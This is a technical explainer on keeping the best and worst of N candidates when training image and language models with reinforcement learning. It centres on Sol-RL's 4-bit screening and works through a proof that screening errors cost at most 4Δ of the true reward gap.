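# Choosing the best and worst of N candidates with a noisy reward, and how much of the true reward gap is left for training

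## Why training keeps the best and worst of many candidates

Reinforcement learning trains a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, on scores for its own outputs. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The adjusted model then produces the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that, unlike ordinary training on a fixed dataset, this loop keeps needing fresh outputs because the model changes with every update.

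Some methods generate many more outputs than they train on. They rank the outputs for each prompt, keep a few from the top and a few from the bottom, and discard the rest. If the ranking uses a low-compute or inaccurate score, some of the kept outputs won't be among the true best or worst, so the gap in true reward between the two groups will be smaller than the full set could have provided.

A *candidate* is one output that the model generates for a prompt during training; most papers call it a "rollout". The *pool* is all N candidates for one prompt, and the *kept set* is the K candidates used in the update. Sol-RL, an image-training system from *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ranks its pool using rough, low-precision images. From a pool of N = 96, it keeps the 12 highest-scoring candidates and the 12 lowest, so K = 24.

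A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by checking it, but no program can check whether a picture looks good. Scores for pictures therefore usually come from a *reward model*, a learned scorer that predicts how good people would judge an output to be. Annotators pick one of two images made for the same prompt, and training pushes the score of the chosen image above the score of the other. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives the usual loss for such a pair as −log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred image and r₂ the score of the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference, a gap of 3 between two candidates for the same prompt is more informative than a score of 8 by itself, which is one reason to follow gaps rather than scores.

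The simplest way to use a pool of candidates is *best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no training. Keeping both ends of a pool amounts to running best-of-N for the highest score and again for the lowest on the same candidates.

### From scores to an update

The training method behind most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, with 64 sampled answers per question. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect from a prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares each candidate with the others in its group. The *advantage* of candidate i is

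Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the candidate's reward, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage sets the weight and the direction of that candidate's contribution to the update. A positive advantage makes outputs like it more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Six candidates with rewards 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 8 have a mean reward of 5. The squared distances from the mean add up to 24, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.

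| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Reward minus mean | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +3 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +1.5 |

Candidate D takes as much compute to generate as any other but contributes nothing, and B and C contribute a little. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5, and A and F account for 3 of that.

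Dividing by σ can give small reward differences the same weight as large ones, which matters when scores are noisy. If the six rewards had been 4.97, 4.99, 4.99, 5.00, 5.02 and 5.03, the advantages would be the same as in the table, even though a small scoring error could reverse the candidates' order. *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that in image training, groups with nearly equal rewards yield advantages that amplify uninformative differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias in question answering, where questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong have a small σ and so receive larger advantages. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the compute used to generate the group produces no update.

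### Why the pool outgrows the kept set

If the middle of a group contributes so little, an obvious step is to generate more candidates and train only on those with the highest and lowest rewards. Adding candidates can widen the gap between the highest and lowest reward but never narrow it.

In the ExploreNet experiments, Li and colleagues tested this directly by generating 16 images per prompt and training on 8 of them, choosing the 8 with the greatest spread of rewards, 8 at random, or the 8 with the smallest spread. The pool, the number kept and the optimiser stayed the same. The model learned fastest with the greatest spread and slowest with the smallest, and the ordering held on eight of nine evaluation metrics. In a larger run, they generated 48 images and trained on the 24 with the greatest spread. The model scored 0.555 on GenEval2, which tests whether an image satisfies several requirements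 in its prompt, compared with 0.498 after ordinary training on 24 unselected images. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Rollouts are Useful* that training only on the candidates with the highest rewards can make a language model markedly worse, which they attribute to the missing negative feedback. Their own rule keeps the set of candidates whose rewards vary most, which always come from the top and bottom of the reward range. For images, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *DanceGRPO* that training converged faster when they kept the top and bottom eight candidates from larger pools, though this made sampling less efficient.

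K fixes the work of the update, while the work of generation grows with N, so a larger pool adds time to generation. When Li and colleagues generated all 96 images at full precision in order to train on 24, generation took about two thirds of each training iteration: 184 of 274 seconds on the image model FLUX.1, 451 of 691 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 65 of 95 on SANA, a smaller model. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that, for a small language model, generation time rises roughly in proportion to the number of candidates. If the same holds for FLUX.1, a pool of 24 would need about 46 seconds of generation, plus 90 seconds for everything else. Going from 24 candidates to 96 would then add about 138 seconds per iteration to generate 72 more images, though the update would still use only 24.

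Image generators need especially heavy computation for each candidate because they build a picture by removing noise in steps. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, put the usual number at dozens to hundreds of steps per image. Language models vary more in how much of the training time goes to generation. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which generation takes roughly 70%, 85% or over 90% of a training step, and measured 49% to 58% on their own workloads, which had shorter responses. For Xu and colleagues, the update was the bottleneck instead. On their hardware, generating in large batches cut the time per token 21-fold, while the update ran out of memory beyond 32 candidates per processor. They could generate a big pool quickly, and selected from it to keep the update small. The case for a score that needs little compute is therefore strongest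 where finishing a candidate needs a lot, as it does for images and long reasoning.

Selecting candidates after generating them doesn't recover the compute already used, so the saving has to come from ranking them before they are generated in full. Sol-RL does this with its rough images. *Expand and Prune* (2025) starts with a large pool and drops candidates partway through generation. *Divergent Paths* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, using a predictor to estimate whether an attempt at a task will succeed. Once the estimate passes a confidence threshold, the attempt stops and the prediction becomes its reward. The prediction is therefore used in the training update, whereas Sol-RL uses its early scores only to decide which candidates to regenerate at full quality. ExploreNet instead avoids oversampling by learning to place the random noise so that a small group already has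 a wide spread. With 24 images per prompt, it scored 0.567 on GenEval2, slightly above the result from selecting 24 out of 48.

### Three rewards and two errors

Once a cheap score does the ranking, the word "reward" can refer to three different numbers for the same candidate.

The *screening score*, R̃, is a noisy score that takes little compute and is used to rank the pool. The *full score*, R, is the reward model's score of the candidate generated at full quality. The *target reward*, U, is what the designers want, such as the verdict of careful human judges. In Sol-RL, the same reward model computes R̃ from a rough image and R from a finished one.

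The full score R is only a reward model's prediction of human judgement, and these predictions are not very good. Papers on screening still tend to call it the true reward. Li and colleagues write of "true oracle rewards", which is reasonable for their argument because they ask whether rough images give the same ranking as finished ones. Their experiments score images with CLIPScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested all four on pairs of images from HPDv3, a collection of human preferences, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIPScore agreed with the human choice on 48.6% of pairs, ImageReward on 58.6%, HPSv2 on 65.3% and PickScore on 65.6%. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its text and was not trained on preferences, which may explain its result. A newer reward model, from *HPSv3* (2025), reaches 76.9%.

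These percentages probably understate how well a reward model separates the best and worst candidates in a large pool, which differ more than an ordinary pair. Annotators also disagree with each other. In *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), two individual annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs in one test set and 78.1% in another. A target reward based on human judgement therefore has to be something like the average opinion of many people, and one annotator's choice is a noisy measurement of that average.

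The distance from the cheap score to the target splits into two parts:

R̃ − U = (R̃ − R) + (R − U)

The first bracket is the *screening error*, and Δ is the largest absolute value it can have for any candidate. The second is the *reward-model error*, and η is its largest absolute value, if it is bounded.

Screening error and reward-model error need different remedies. An engineer can measure screening error using only machine time, by generating a candidate both ways, scoring both versions and subtracting one score from the other. Measuring reward-model error requires people, and the error can grow during training because the reward model usually stays frozen while the images it scores become less like the ones it was trained on. In *HPSv3++*, the spread of the older HPSv3 model's scores within a group shrank from 1.07 to 0.82 as training went on, so the model was becoming less able to tell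 candidates apart.

*Over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score past the point where the target reward stops rising or falls. Xue and colleagues saw something similar when they trained on a single preference score, HPS-v2.1. On FLUX, the score rose from 0.304 to 0.372, but results on GenEval, a separate test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, fell from 0.659 to 0.561. They also describe images from training on that score alone as unnatural and "oily".

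### What selection leaves of the gap

Suppose six candidates, A to F, have full scores of 2, 4, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Their screening scores can differ from their full scores by at most Δ = 1.2, and are 3.2, 2.8, 4.5, 5.0, 8.0 and 7.5. The selection rule uses only the screening scores, so it picks E as the best candidate, though F has a higher full score, and B as the worst, though A has a lower one.

| Gap | Definition | Value here |
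|---|---|---|
| Full gap, W* | Highest minus lowest full score in the pool | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Observed gap, W̃ | Highest minus lowest screening score in the pool | 8.0 − 2.8 = 5.2 |
| Retained gap, Ŵ | Full score of the candidate screened as best, minus that of the candidate screened as worst | 7 − 4 = 3 |

Half of the full gap is lost, but someone who looked only at the screening scores would have seen a gap of 5.2 and had little reason for concern.

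The target reward adds a third pin for each candidate. Suppose careful judges would put F at 5, because its high full score comes from a glossy finish that they dislike. Perfect screening would move every hollow pin onto the solid pin beside it and bring the retained gap back to 6. It would also make F the best candidate again, so the update would push the model towards the gloss that the judges dislike.

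Li and colleagues proved that when a noisy score is used to choose the candidates, Ŵ is at most 4Δ below W*. For these six candidates, that bound is 4.8, and the actual loss is 3. The bound depends only on Δ and does not include η.

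## Screening a large pool with a cheap score

Sol-RL saves compute on each candidate by generating it in fewer steps and with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. For each prompt, Li and colleagues draw 96 samples of random starting noise, or *seeds*, and a 4-bit copy of the model turns each seed into an image in 6 steps. A reward model scores these rough images, and Sol-RL keeps only the seeds of the 12 highest-scoring and 12 lowest-scoring images. The 16-bit model generates new images from those 24 seeds in 10 steps. Sol-RL trains on the new images, then rounds the updated weights to 4 bits for the next batch.

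### Why the same seed gives a similar image

A 4-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. It can therefore represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. NVFP4, the NVIDIA format that Sol-RL uses, stretches this short list to fit real weights by giving each block of 16 numbers its own scale. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on 4-bit training of language models, gives the rounded value of a number x as

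x̂ = S · s · Q(x / (S · s))

where s is the scale of the block, S is a scale for the whole array, and Q rounds to the nearest 4-bit value. If the two scales multiply to 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. In return, NVIDIA's recent processors can do up to four times as many of these operations per second as 16-bit ones.

The image keeps its overall layout despite these errors because Sol-RL's sampler is deterministic. The seed is the only random input, so the same seed, prompt and weights always produce the same image. At each step the model computes how to change the image, and rounding alters that change slightly. In Li and colleagues' examples, the 4-bit and 16-bit images share subjects and layout but differ in fine detail. They argue that the seed largely determines the layout and that the layout strongly affects the reward, so a seed that scores well in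 the rough version should usually score well in the final one.

Text is more sensitive to rounding errors. A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *TRIAGE* describes how a small rounding error can change a token, which changes the context for every later token. An answer regenerated in 16-bit could be quite different from the 4-bit answer that was selected, so Sol-RL's method doesn't carry over directly to language models.

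### Why Sol-RL regenerates the images it keeps

Li and colleagues also tried training on the 4-bit images directly, but training became unstable and the reward ended up lower than with 16-bit images. One cause is that Sol-RL's training objective, DiffusionNFT, uses the generated images as targets, so the 16-bit model learns to imitate rounding artefacts in high-scoring images. The images also come from a slightly different model from the one the optimiser is updating.

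GRPO-style methods have a related problem even though they don't use images as targets. They use the ratio between a sample's probability under the model in training and its probability under the model that generated it. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system for language and image models, notes that any rounding difference between the training and generation programs enters this ratio and pushes the update in a meaningless direction. One remedy is to make the two programs more alike. *QUADS* (2026) does this for language models by rounding the trainer's weights to NVFP4 as well, while leaving the intermediate values unrounded.

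Sol-RL uses the 4-bit images only to choose seeds, so 4-bit artefacts don't enter the training images. A screening error can still put the wrong seed in the kept set.

### How closely the two rankings agree

Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the 4-bit and 16-bit rankings with *Spearman's ρ* and *Kendall's τ*. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the candidates' ranks in the two lists. Kendall's τ is the share of candidate pairs that are in the same order in both lists minus the share that are in opposite orders. Each equals 1 for identical rankings and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

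| Reward model | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.900 | 0.752 |
| HPSv2 | 0.943 | 0.827 |
| ImageReward | 0.932 | 0.807 |
| PickScore | 0.934 | 0.806 |
| Average | 0.927 | 0.798 |

A Kendall's τ of 0.798 means that about 10% of pairs change order, or about 460 of the 4,560 pairs in a pool of 96. Most of these pairs are probably close neighbours in the ranking, and a swap in the middle of the pool does no harm because Sol-RL discards both candidates.

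Swaps at the ends matter, but neither statistic gives them extra weight. The six candidates in the previous section's example have a Spearman's ρ of 0.84. Twelve of their 15 pairs keep the same order, one is tied on full score, and two are reversed. The reversed pairs are A and B at the bottom and E and F at the top, and reversing them removed half of the full gap.

### What the 96.9% match probably measures

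To check the ends of the ranking, Li and colleagues report a "Top/Bottom-k Match", defined as the exact overlap between the k best (or worst) candidates in 4-bit and in 16-bit. The average for the top 4 is 96.9%, which would mean the screen almost never misses one of the four best images.

The reported 96.9% match for the top 4 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reported data. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of about 0.94, which would give roughly the reported values of ρ and τ, the two top-4 sets would overlap by about 70%. Overlap should also rise with k, because a larger set has a smaller share of its members near the cutoff. The same calculation gives about 77% for the top 12, but the reported match falls to 93.3%.

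The figures make much more sense as the average 16-bit rank of the candidates that the 4-bit screen picked, expressed as a percentage of the pool size. With 96 candidates ranked from 1 (worst) to 96 (best), even a perfect screen would score below 100%, because its four picks would have ranks 93 to 96, which average 94.5.

| k | Reported top match | Perfect screen, average rank | Reported bottom match | Perfect screen, average rank |
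|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.9% | 98.4% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| 12 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 7.5% | 6.8% |

The reported numbers are close to the perfect screen's in every row. The joint normal calculation also predicts an average rank of about 97% for the top-4 picks, near the reported figure. So the match is probably an average rank, though this is an inference from the numbers. NVIDIA's guide to the *Sol-RL* code lists the training setups but doesn't define the match. Li and colleagues also don't report the number of prompts, the number of steps on each side of the comparison, or whether they took the measurements before, during or after training.

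If the inference is right, the screen is still good, because its top four picks would have an average true rank of about 4, compared with 2.5 for a perfect screen. But it would be wrong to conclude that the screen finds 97% of the best candidates.

### The effect on training

Rank agreement is only useful if the trained model improves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues varied the pool size while always training on 24 images, and separately varied the number of screening steps with a pool of 96. They measured the HPSv2 score after training.

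| Pool size, N | HPSv2 | Screening steps | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.3569 | 2 | 0.3587 |
| 48 | 0.3622 | 4 | 0.3650 |
| 72 | 0.3663 | 6 | 0.3686 |
| 96 | 0.3686 | 8 | 0.3659 |

A pool of 24 leaves nothing to discard, so the left half shows a gain of 0.0117 from selection. Each additional 24 candidates helped less than the previous 24. With only 2 screening steps, most of the gain disappears, presumably because the images are still too unformed to rank.

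More steps should improve the ranking or leave it unchanged, so the drop from 6 steps to 8 is probably chance variation between training runs. Li and colleagues give no error bars, but if two runs can differ by 0.0027 by chance, the gain of 0.0023 from 72 candidates to 96 is too small to rely on. The rise from 24 candidates to 96 is more convincing because it is much larger and continues steadily with each increase in the number of candidates.

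The most direct test of screening error is to compare Sol-RL with selection from 96 images generated entirely in 16-bit, after the same number of training steps.

| Model | Sol-RL, HPSv2 | 16-bit selection, HPSv2 | Sol-RL's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA | 0.3686 | 0.3682 | +0.11% |
| FLUX.1 | 0.3688 | 0.3699 | −0.29% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.3762 | 0.3803 | −1.08% |

Li and colleagues describe these results as on par, with a gap of about 1% at most. That is fair for FLUX.1 and SANA, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a percentage of the whole score may understate the loss. The difference is 0.0041, while selection gained 0.0117 in total in the pool-size experiment. Li and colleagues don't name the model in that experiment, though its best score matches the SANA result exactly. If selection helps Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by a similar amount, screening lost about a third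 of the benefit. With one run per setting, that loss could also be partly chance.

### How much time screening saves

Screening sped up generation by a factor of 2.33 on FLUX.1, 2.41 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 1.41 on SANA. Whole training iterations sped up less, by factors of 1.62, 1.61 and 1.25, because screening does not shorten the update.

On FLUX.1, Sol-RL's two stages took 79 seconds per iteration, compared with 184 for generating all 96 candidates in 16-bit. Regenerating 24 images should take about 46 of those 79 seconds, which leaves roughly 33 for screening all 96 candidates. Each rough image therefore took less than a fifth as long as a finished one. Even if screening took no time, regeneration and the rest of the iteration would still take 136 seconds, compared with 274 for an iteration with full 16-bit selection. So for this model and this K, no screening method could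 much more than double the speed.

Some of the measured speedup may come from compiling the model, which optimises it in advance to run faster, rather than from 4-bit arithmetic. Sol-RL uses compiled models in both stages. NVIDIA's guide lists uncompiled and compiled versions of 16-bit selection from 96, and calls the uncompiled one "naive". Li and colleagues also call their timing baseline "naive", so it may be uncompiled.

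The headline speedup of up to 4.64 times comes from comparing Sol-RL with DiffusionNFT trained on all 24 of 24 images, and measuring how long Sol-RL takes to reach DiffusionNFT's final score. It therefore includes both the benefit of selecting from a larger pool and the savings from screening. With the same GPU hours on FLUX.1, Sol-RL reached 1.7636 on ImageReward and DiffusionNFT reached 1.6707.

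### When a cheap ranking stops working

Sol-RL's rankings agree so well partly because its rough and finished images are not very far apart. *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (Jia, Liu and Wang, 2026) reports a harder test, which compared 3-step images with 60-step images from the same seeds on two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. With DDIM, a standard sampler, Spearman's ρ was between −0.03 and 0.17, so the rough images were close to useless for ranking. A better sampler, DPM++, gave 0.10 to 0.41. Training small corrections to make the rough images resemble the finished ones raised ρ to between 0.23 and 0.59.

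The number of steps probably explains much of the difference from Sol-RL's 0.927. Guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence on the image, also matters because it makes the path from noise to image harder to follow in a few steps. On SDXL with PickScore, the corrected images had a ρ of 0.593 at the lowest guidance setting and 0.347 at the highest. Sol-RL turns guidance off for SANA and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and sets it to 1 for FLUX.1.

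Jia and colleagues also ran a selection test on FLUX.1-dev, the version of FLUX.1 that Li and colleagues trained. For each of 512 prompts, they made eight 4-step previews, picked the one with the highest score, and generated its finished image in 28 steps. The finished images had an average ImageReward score of 1.14, compared with 0.95 for picking at random and 1.36 for finishing all eight images before choosing. Selecting by preview therefore captured a little under half of the available gain, with 60 model evaluations per prompt instead of 224. Previews from a distilled model, trained to make good images in few steps, captured only about a fifth, because sharp previews help little when they show different pictures from the finished images.

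Lai, An and colleagues (2026), in *SPOTLIGHT*, screened seeds with the model's weights from before the latest update, which let them use processors that would otherwise sit idle during training. They compared five pairs of consecutive checkpoints, with 32 seeds per prompt, and the old and new weights ranked the seeds similarly. They warn that cutting the number of steps distorts the rewards. Their system instead keeps the full schedule and reuses intermediate results from one step to the next when little has changed.

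A screen's apparent error also depends on which finished image it is compared with. Sol-RL trains on images generated in 10 steps, but Li and colleagues evaluate the trained models with 28 or 40. A screen that predicts the 10-step score well could be worse at predicting the score of a 40-step image. The 10-step score is the right comparison for selecting training data, because the update uses the 10-step images.

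### Measuring screening error on another system

Li and colleagues give an upper limit on Δ. They multiply the total rounding error along the path from noise to image by how quickly nearby paths drift apart and by how quickly the reward changes as the image changes. They don't estimate either factor or give a value of Δ for any reward model. Measuring the error is more practical, because the limit depends exponentially on the drift and could easily be too large to be useful.

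The measurement needs a sample of training prompts and, for each one, a pool of the size that training will use. The two versions of a candidate must share the same seed, weights and reward model, and differ only in the generation settings. The error for candidate i is then

dᵢ = R̃ᵢ − Rᵢ

Many of these errors will share an offset. Rough images may all score lower because they are blurrier, for example, but lowering every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which candidates the screen picks. The offset should therefore come out before anyone calculates Δ. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest error makes the largest remaining error as small as possible:

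Δ for the prompt = (largest dᵢ − smallest dᵢ) / 2

Suppose the six candidates from the previous section had screening scores 2 points lower than before.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score, R | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Screening score, R̃ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Error, d | −0.8 | −3.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Error without the offset of −2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

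The largest raw error is 3.2, but only 1.2 of it can affect the ranking. Since the worst-case loss is 4Δ, including the offset in Δ would raise the limit from 4.8 to 12.8, more than twice the full gap. Each prompt needs its own offset because rough versions of a crowded street may lose more than rough versions of a plain portrait.

A useful report gives the median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum of the absolute errors. For the percentiles, subtracting each prompt's median error is more stable than subtracting the midpoint, because a single unusual candidate can shift the midpoint. Dividing the errors by the standard deviation of the full scores for the same prompt makes them comparable across reward models. An error of 0.05 would be large on HPSv2, where Sol-RL's whole gain from selection was 0.0117, but small on ImageReward.

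The largest error in a sample may be smaller than the largest error across all prompts. If the test covers n randomly chosen prompts, an engineer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of all such prompts would exceed the largest error found. For 100 prompts, that is 3%. Here n must count prompts rather than images, because candidates for the same prompt tend to have related errors. This makes 9,600 images from 100 prompts much weaker evidence than 9,600 separate prompts. Testing pools of 8 and then training with pools of 96 would also underestimate the largest error per prompt.

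Errors at the ends of the ranking need to be measured separately. Candidates at the top of a noisy ranking are there partly because their errors are positive, while some of the true best rank lower because their errors are negative. In the example, E has an error of +1.0 and F has −0.5, and the difference of 1.5 reverses their true gap of 1. Jia and colleagues measure the loss at the top as *regret*, the highest full score in the pool minus the full score of the selected candidate. The regret here is 8 − 7 = 1. The same calculation at the bottom gives 4 − 2 = 2, and the two add up to the 3 points lost from the full gap. When training keeps 12 candidates from each end, the average full score of each group is more informative than the score of a single candidate, and an engineer can compare it with the average that perfect screening would have given.

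If the errors are too large, two more runs can help find the cause. One uses 4-bit arithmetic with the full number of steps, and the other uses 16-bit arithmetic with the reduced number. These checks are quick, since Li and colleagues generated a whole iteration's pool on FLUX.1 in 16-bit in about three minutes on eight GPUs.

The measurement also needs to be repeated as training changes the model. Sol-RL already generates both a rough and a finished image from each of the 24 seeds it keeps in every iteration, so repeating the measurement on those seeds takes little extra compute. Finding excellent candidates that the screen wrongly discarded requires occasionally generating finished images from a random sample of the rejected seeds.

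## Calculating the reward gap that must survive

Li and colleagues prove that the gap retained after screening, Ŵ, is at least W* − 4Δ, where W* is the full gap. The proof's only condition is that no candidate's screening score differs from its full score by more than Δ. The scores can follow any distribution, and the errors don't have to be random or independent of each other.

### Why the loss is at most 4Δ

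Call the candidate with the highest full score the *real best* and the candidate with the highest screening score the *picked best*. Three inequalities connect their scores:

1. R(picked best) ≥ R̃(picked best) − Δ, because a screening score can exceed the full score by at most Δ.
2. R̃(picked best) ≥ R̃(real best), because the screen picks the highest screening score.
3. R̃(real best) ≥ R(real best) − Δ, because a screening score can fall below the full score by at most Δ.

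Putting them together gives

R(picked best) ≥ R(real best) − 2Δ

The same steps with the signs reversed show that the picked worst is at most 2Δ above the real worst:

R(picked worst) ≤ R(real worst) + 2Δ

Subtracting the second result from the first gives the bound:

Ŵ ≥ W* − 4Δ

Each end can lose 2Δ rather than Δ because a wrong pick involves two errors, with one candidate scored too high and another too low.

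To guarantee that at least half of the full gap survives, Δ must be at most W*/8. To guarantee 90%, it must be at most W*/40, which is hard for a rough image to meet.

Most pools will lose less than the bound. Candidates A to F, for example, lost 3 points out of a possible 4.8, and their errors explain part of the difference. The loss at the top is at most the error of the picked best minus the error of the real best, which is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5. The loss at the bottom is at most the error of the real worst minus the error of the picked worst, which is 1.2 − (−1.2) = 2.4. These limits add up to 3.9 instead of 4.8 because the errors at the top are smaller than Δ.

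### A pool that loses almost 4Δ

A small example shows that the number 4 can't be improved. Here Δ = 0.1, and every error is as large as it can be.

| Candidate | Full score | Error | Screening score | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.80 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | +0.1 | 0.81 | Best |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.1 | 0.19 | Worst |
| 4 | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.20 | |

The full gap is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and the retained gap is 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42. The loss is 0.38, just under the limit of 0.40. If the two middle candidates had full scores of 0.701 and 0.299, the screen would make the same picks and the loss would be 0.398. Moving those scores closer to 0.70 and 0.30 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.40, so a bound of 3.9Δ would be false.

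Such a large loss requires close rivals to both the real best and the real worst candidates, and four errors near their maximum that all favor the rivals. If no other candidate has a full score within 2Δ of the real best's, the screen always finds the real best.

### Using the gap that the screen observes

W* is awkward to use during training because calculating it means generating every candidate at full quality, whereas the observed gap W̃ is available for every prompt. Li and colleagues give only the 4Δ bound, but the same argument gives a bound in terms of W̃, as well as the other variants below.

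The picked best has a full score at most Δ below its screening score, and the picked worst has one at most Δ above. So

Ŵ ≥ W̃ − 2Δ

Only two errors matter here, because the screening scores of the picks are known. This bound is never weaker than the original, since the observed gap is at least W* − 2Δ. For candidates A to F, it gives 5.2 − 2.4 = 2.8, close to the actual gap of 3. For the four candidates in the table, it gives 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42, which equals the actual gap.

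The observed gap also limits W* from above, because W* can't exceed W̃ + 2Δ. If W̃ is greater than 2Δ, the share of the full gap that survives is therefore at least

(W̃ − 2Δ) / (W̃ + 2Δ)

At least half of the gap is sure to survive if W̃ is at least 6Δ, and at least 90% if W̃ is at least 38Δ. An engineer could check this for each prompt before generating any finished images, and skip the prompts that fail.

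If the observed gap is small, the retained gap can be negative, meaning the "best" pick is worse than the "worst" pick. Suppose a pool has two candidates with full scores of 0.60 and 0.41, and errors of −0.1 and +0.1. Their screening scores are 0.50 and 0.51, so the screen reverses them and Ŵ = −0.19. Training on these labels would push the model in the wrong direction. Since W̃ can't be negative, Ŵ can't fall below −2Δ, which is −0.2 here. A reversal is impossible if either W̃ is greater than 2Δ or W* is greater than 4Δ.

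### Errors that leave the ranking alone

An offset that all candidates for a prompt share doesn't change which ones are picked as best and worst, as the previous section explained. Li and colleagues' average CLIP scores give a rough idea of the offset's size. On FLUX.1, the average was 27.44 for 16-bit images and 27.10 for 4-bit ones. The differences were smaller on SANA (29.53 and 29.43) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (28.37 and 28.34). These averages could hide larger errors that differ between images, so they can't replace measuring the error for each candidate.

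Rescaling the scores is also harmless, but subtracting an offset doesn't correct for it. Suppose rough images get exactly half the score of finished ones, so that candidates A to F have screening scores of 1, 2, 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4. The ranking is still perfect, so screening loses none of the true gap of 6 between A and F. But the errors run from −1 to −4, which gives Δ = 1.5 after removing the offset. Since 4Δ is also 6, the bound doesn't guarantee that any of the gap survives.

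Doubling the screening scores before calculating the errors solves this. More generally, any strictly increasing function of the screening score produces the same picks, so an engineer can fit such a function on test prompts and use the remaining errors. The bound with W̃ still holds if the observed gap also comes from the adjusted scores.

### Keeping several candidates from each end

The same limit applies to the difference between the two groups' average full scores when training keeps k candidates from each end. The picked top k have the highest total screening score of any k candidates, and switching between screening scores and full scores changes the total for any k candidates by at most kΔ. The picked group's total full score is therefore at most 2kΔ below that of the real top k, and its average is at most 2Δ below. Similarly, the picked bottom group's average is at most 2Δ above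 that of the real bottom k, so the difference between the two averages falls by at most 4Δ.

The limit is tighter if most of the picks are right, because candidates in both the picked and the real group cancel out. If m of the k picks at one end are wrong, the average at that end loses at most

2Δ × m / k

The calculation from Sol-RL's rank correlations in the previous section suggested that about 77% of the top 12 picks are correct, so roughly 3 of the 12 would be wrong. If the same is true of the bottom picks, the worst-case loss falls from 4Δ to about Δ.

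Keeping more candidates can also remove the effect of ordering errors within a group. With k = 1, screening candidates A to F loses half of the full gap because it swaps E with F and A with B. With k = 2, E and F are both in the top group, and A and B are both in the bottom group, so the group averages are 7.5 and 3, the same as with perfect screening. The gap of 4.5 is smaller than the full gap of 6, but none of the reduction comes from screening errors.

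For Xu and colleagues' maximum-variance rule, which Gholipour and colleagues call PODS, the natural quantity to protect is the standard deviation of the kept rewards, calculated with K as the divisor. Screening can reduce this standard deviation by at most 2Δ.

The proof again has three steps. First, the errors in any fixed set of candidates lie between −Δ and +Δ, so their standard deviation is at most Δ, and replacing full scores with screening scores changes the set's standard deviation by at most Δ. Second, the picked set has the largest standard deviation in screening scores, so on those scores it at least matches the ideal set, the one perfect screening would keep. Third, switching from full scores to screening scores lowers the ideal set's standard deviation by at most Δ, and switching back lowers the picked set's by at most another Δ, so the picked set's standard deviation in full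 scores is at most 2Δ below the ideal set's. With K = 2, the standard deviation is half of the gap, so a loss of 2Δ in standard deviation is a loss of 4Δ in the gap.

### Rewards that are only right or wrong

In many mathematics and coding tasks, the full score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If the screening score is a number such as an estimated probability of success, any Δ below 1/2 gives perfect selection, because every correct answer has a screening score above 1/2 and every incorrect one has a score below it. With Δ = 0.4, the general bound guarantees a gap of only 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, even though screening loses none of the gap.

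If the screening score is also 0 or 1, as with a quick checker that accepts or rejects each answer, its error on each answer is either 0 or 1. One wrong verdict makes Δ = 1, and the bound becomes Ŵ ≥ 1 − 4 = −3. This bound is uninformative because the gap between two rewards that are each 0 or 1 can't be less than −1.

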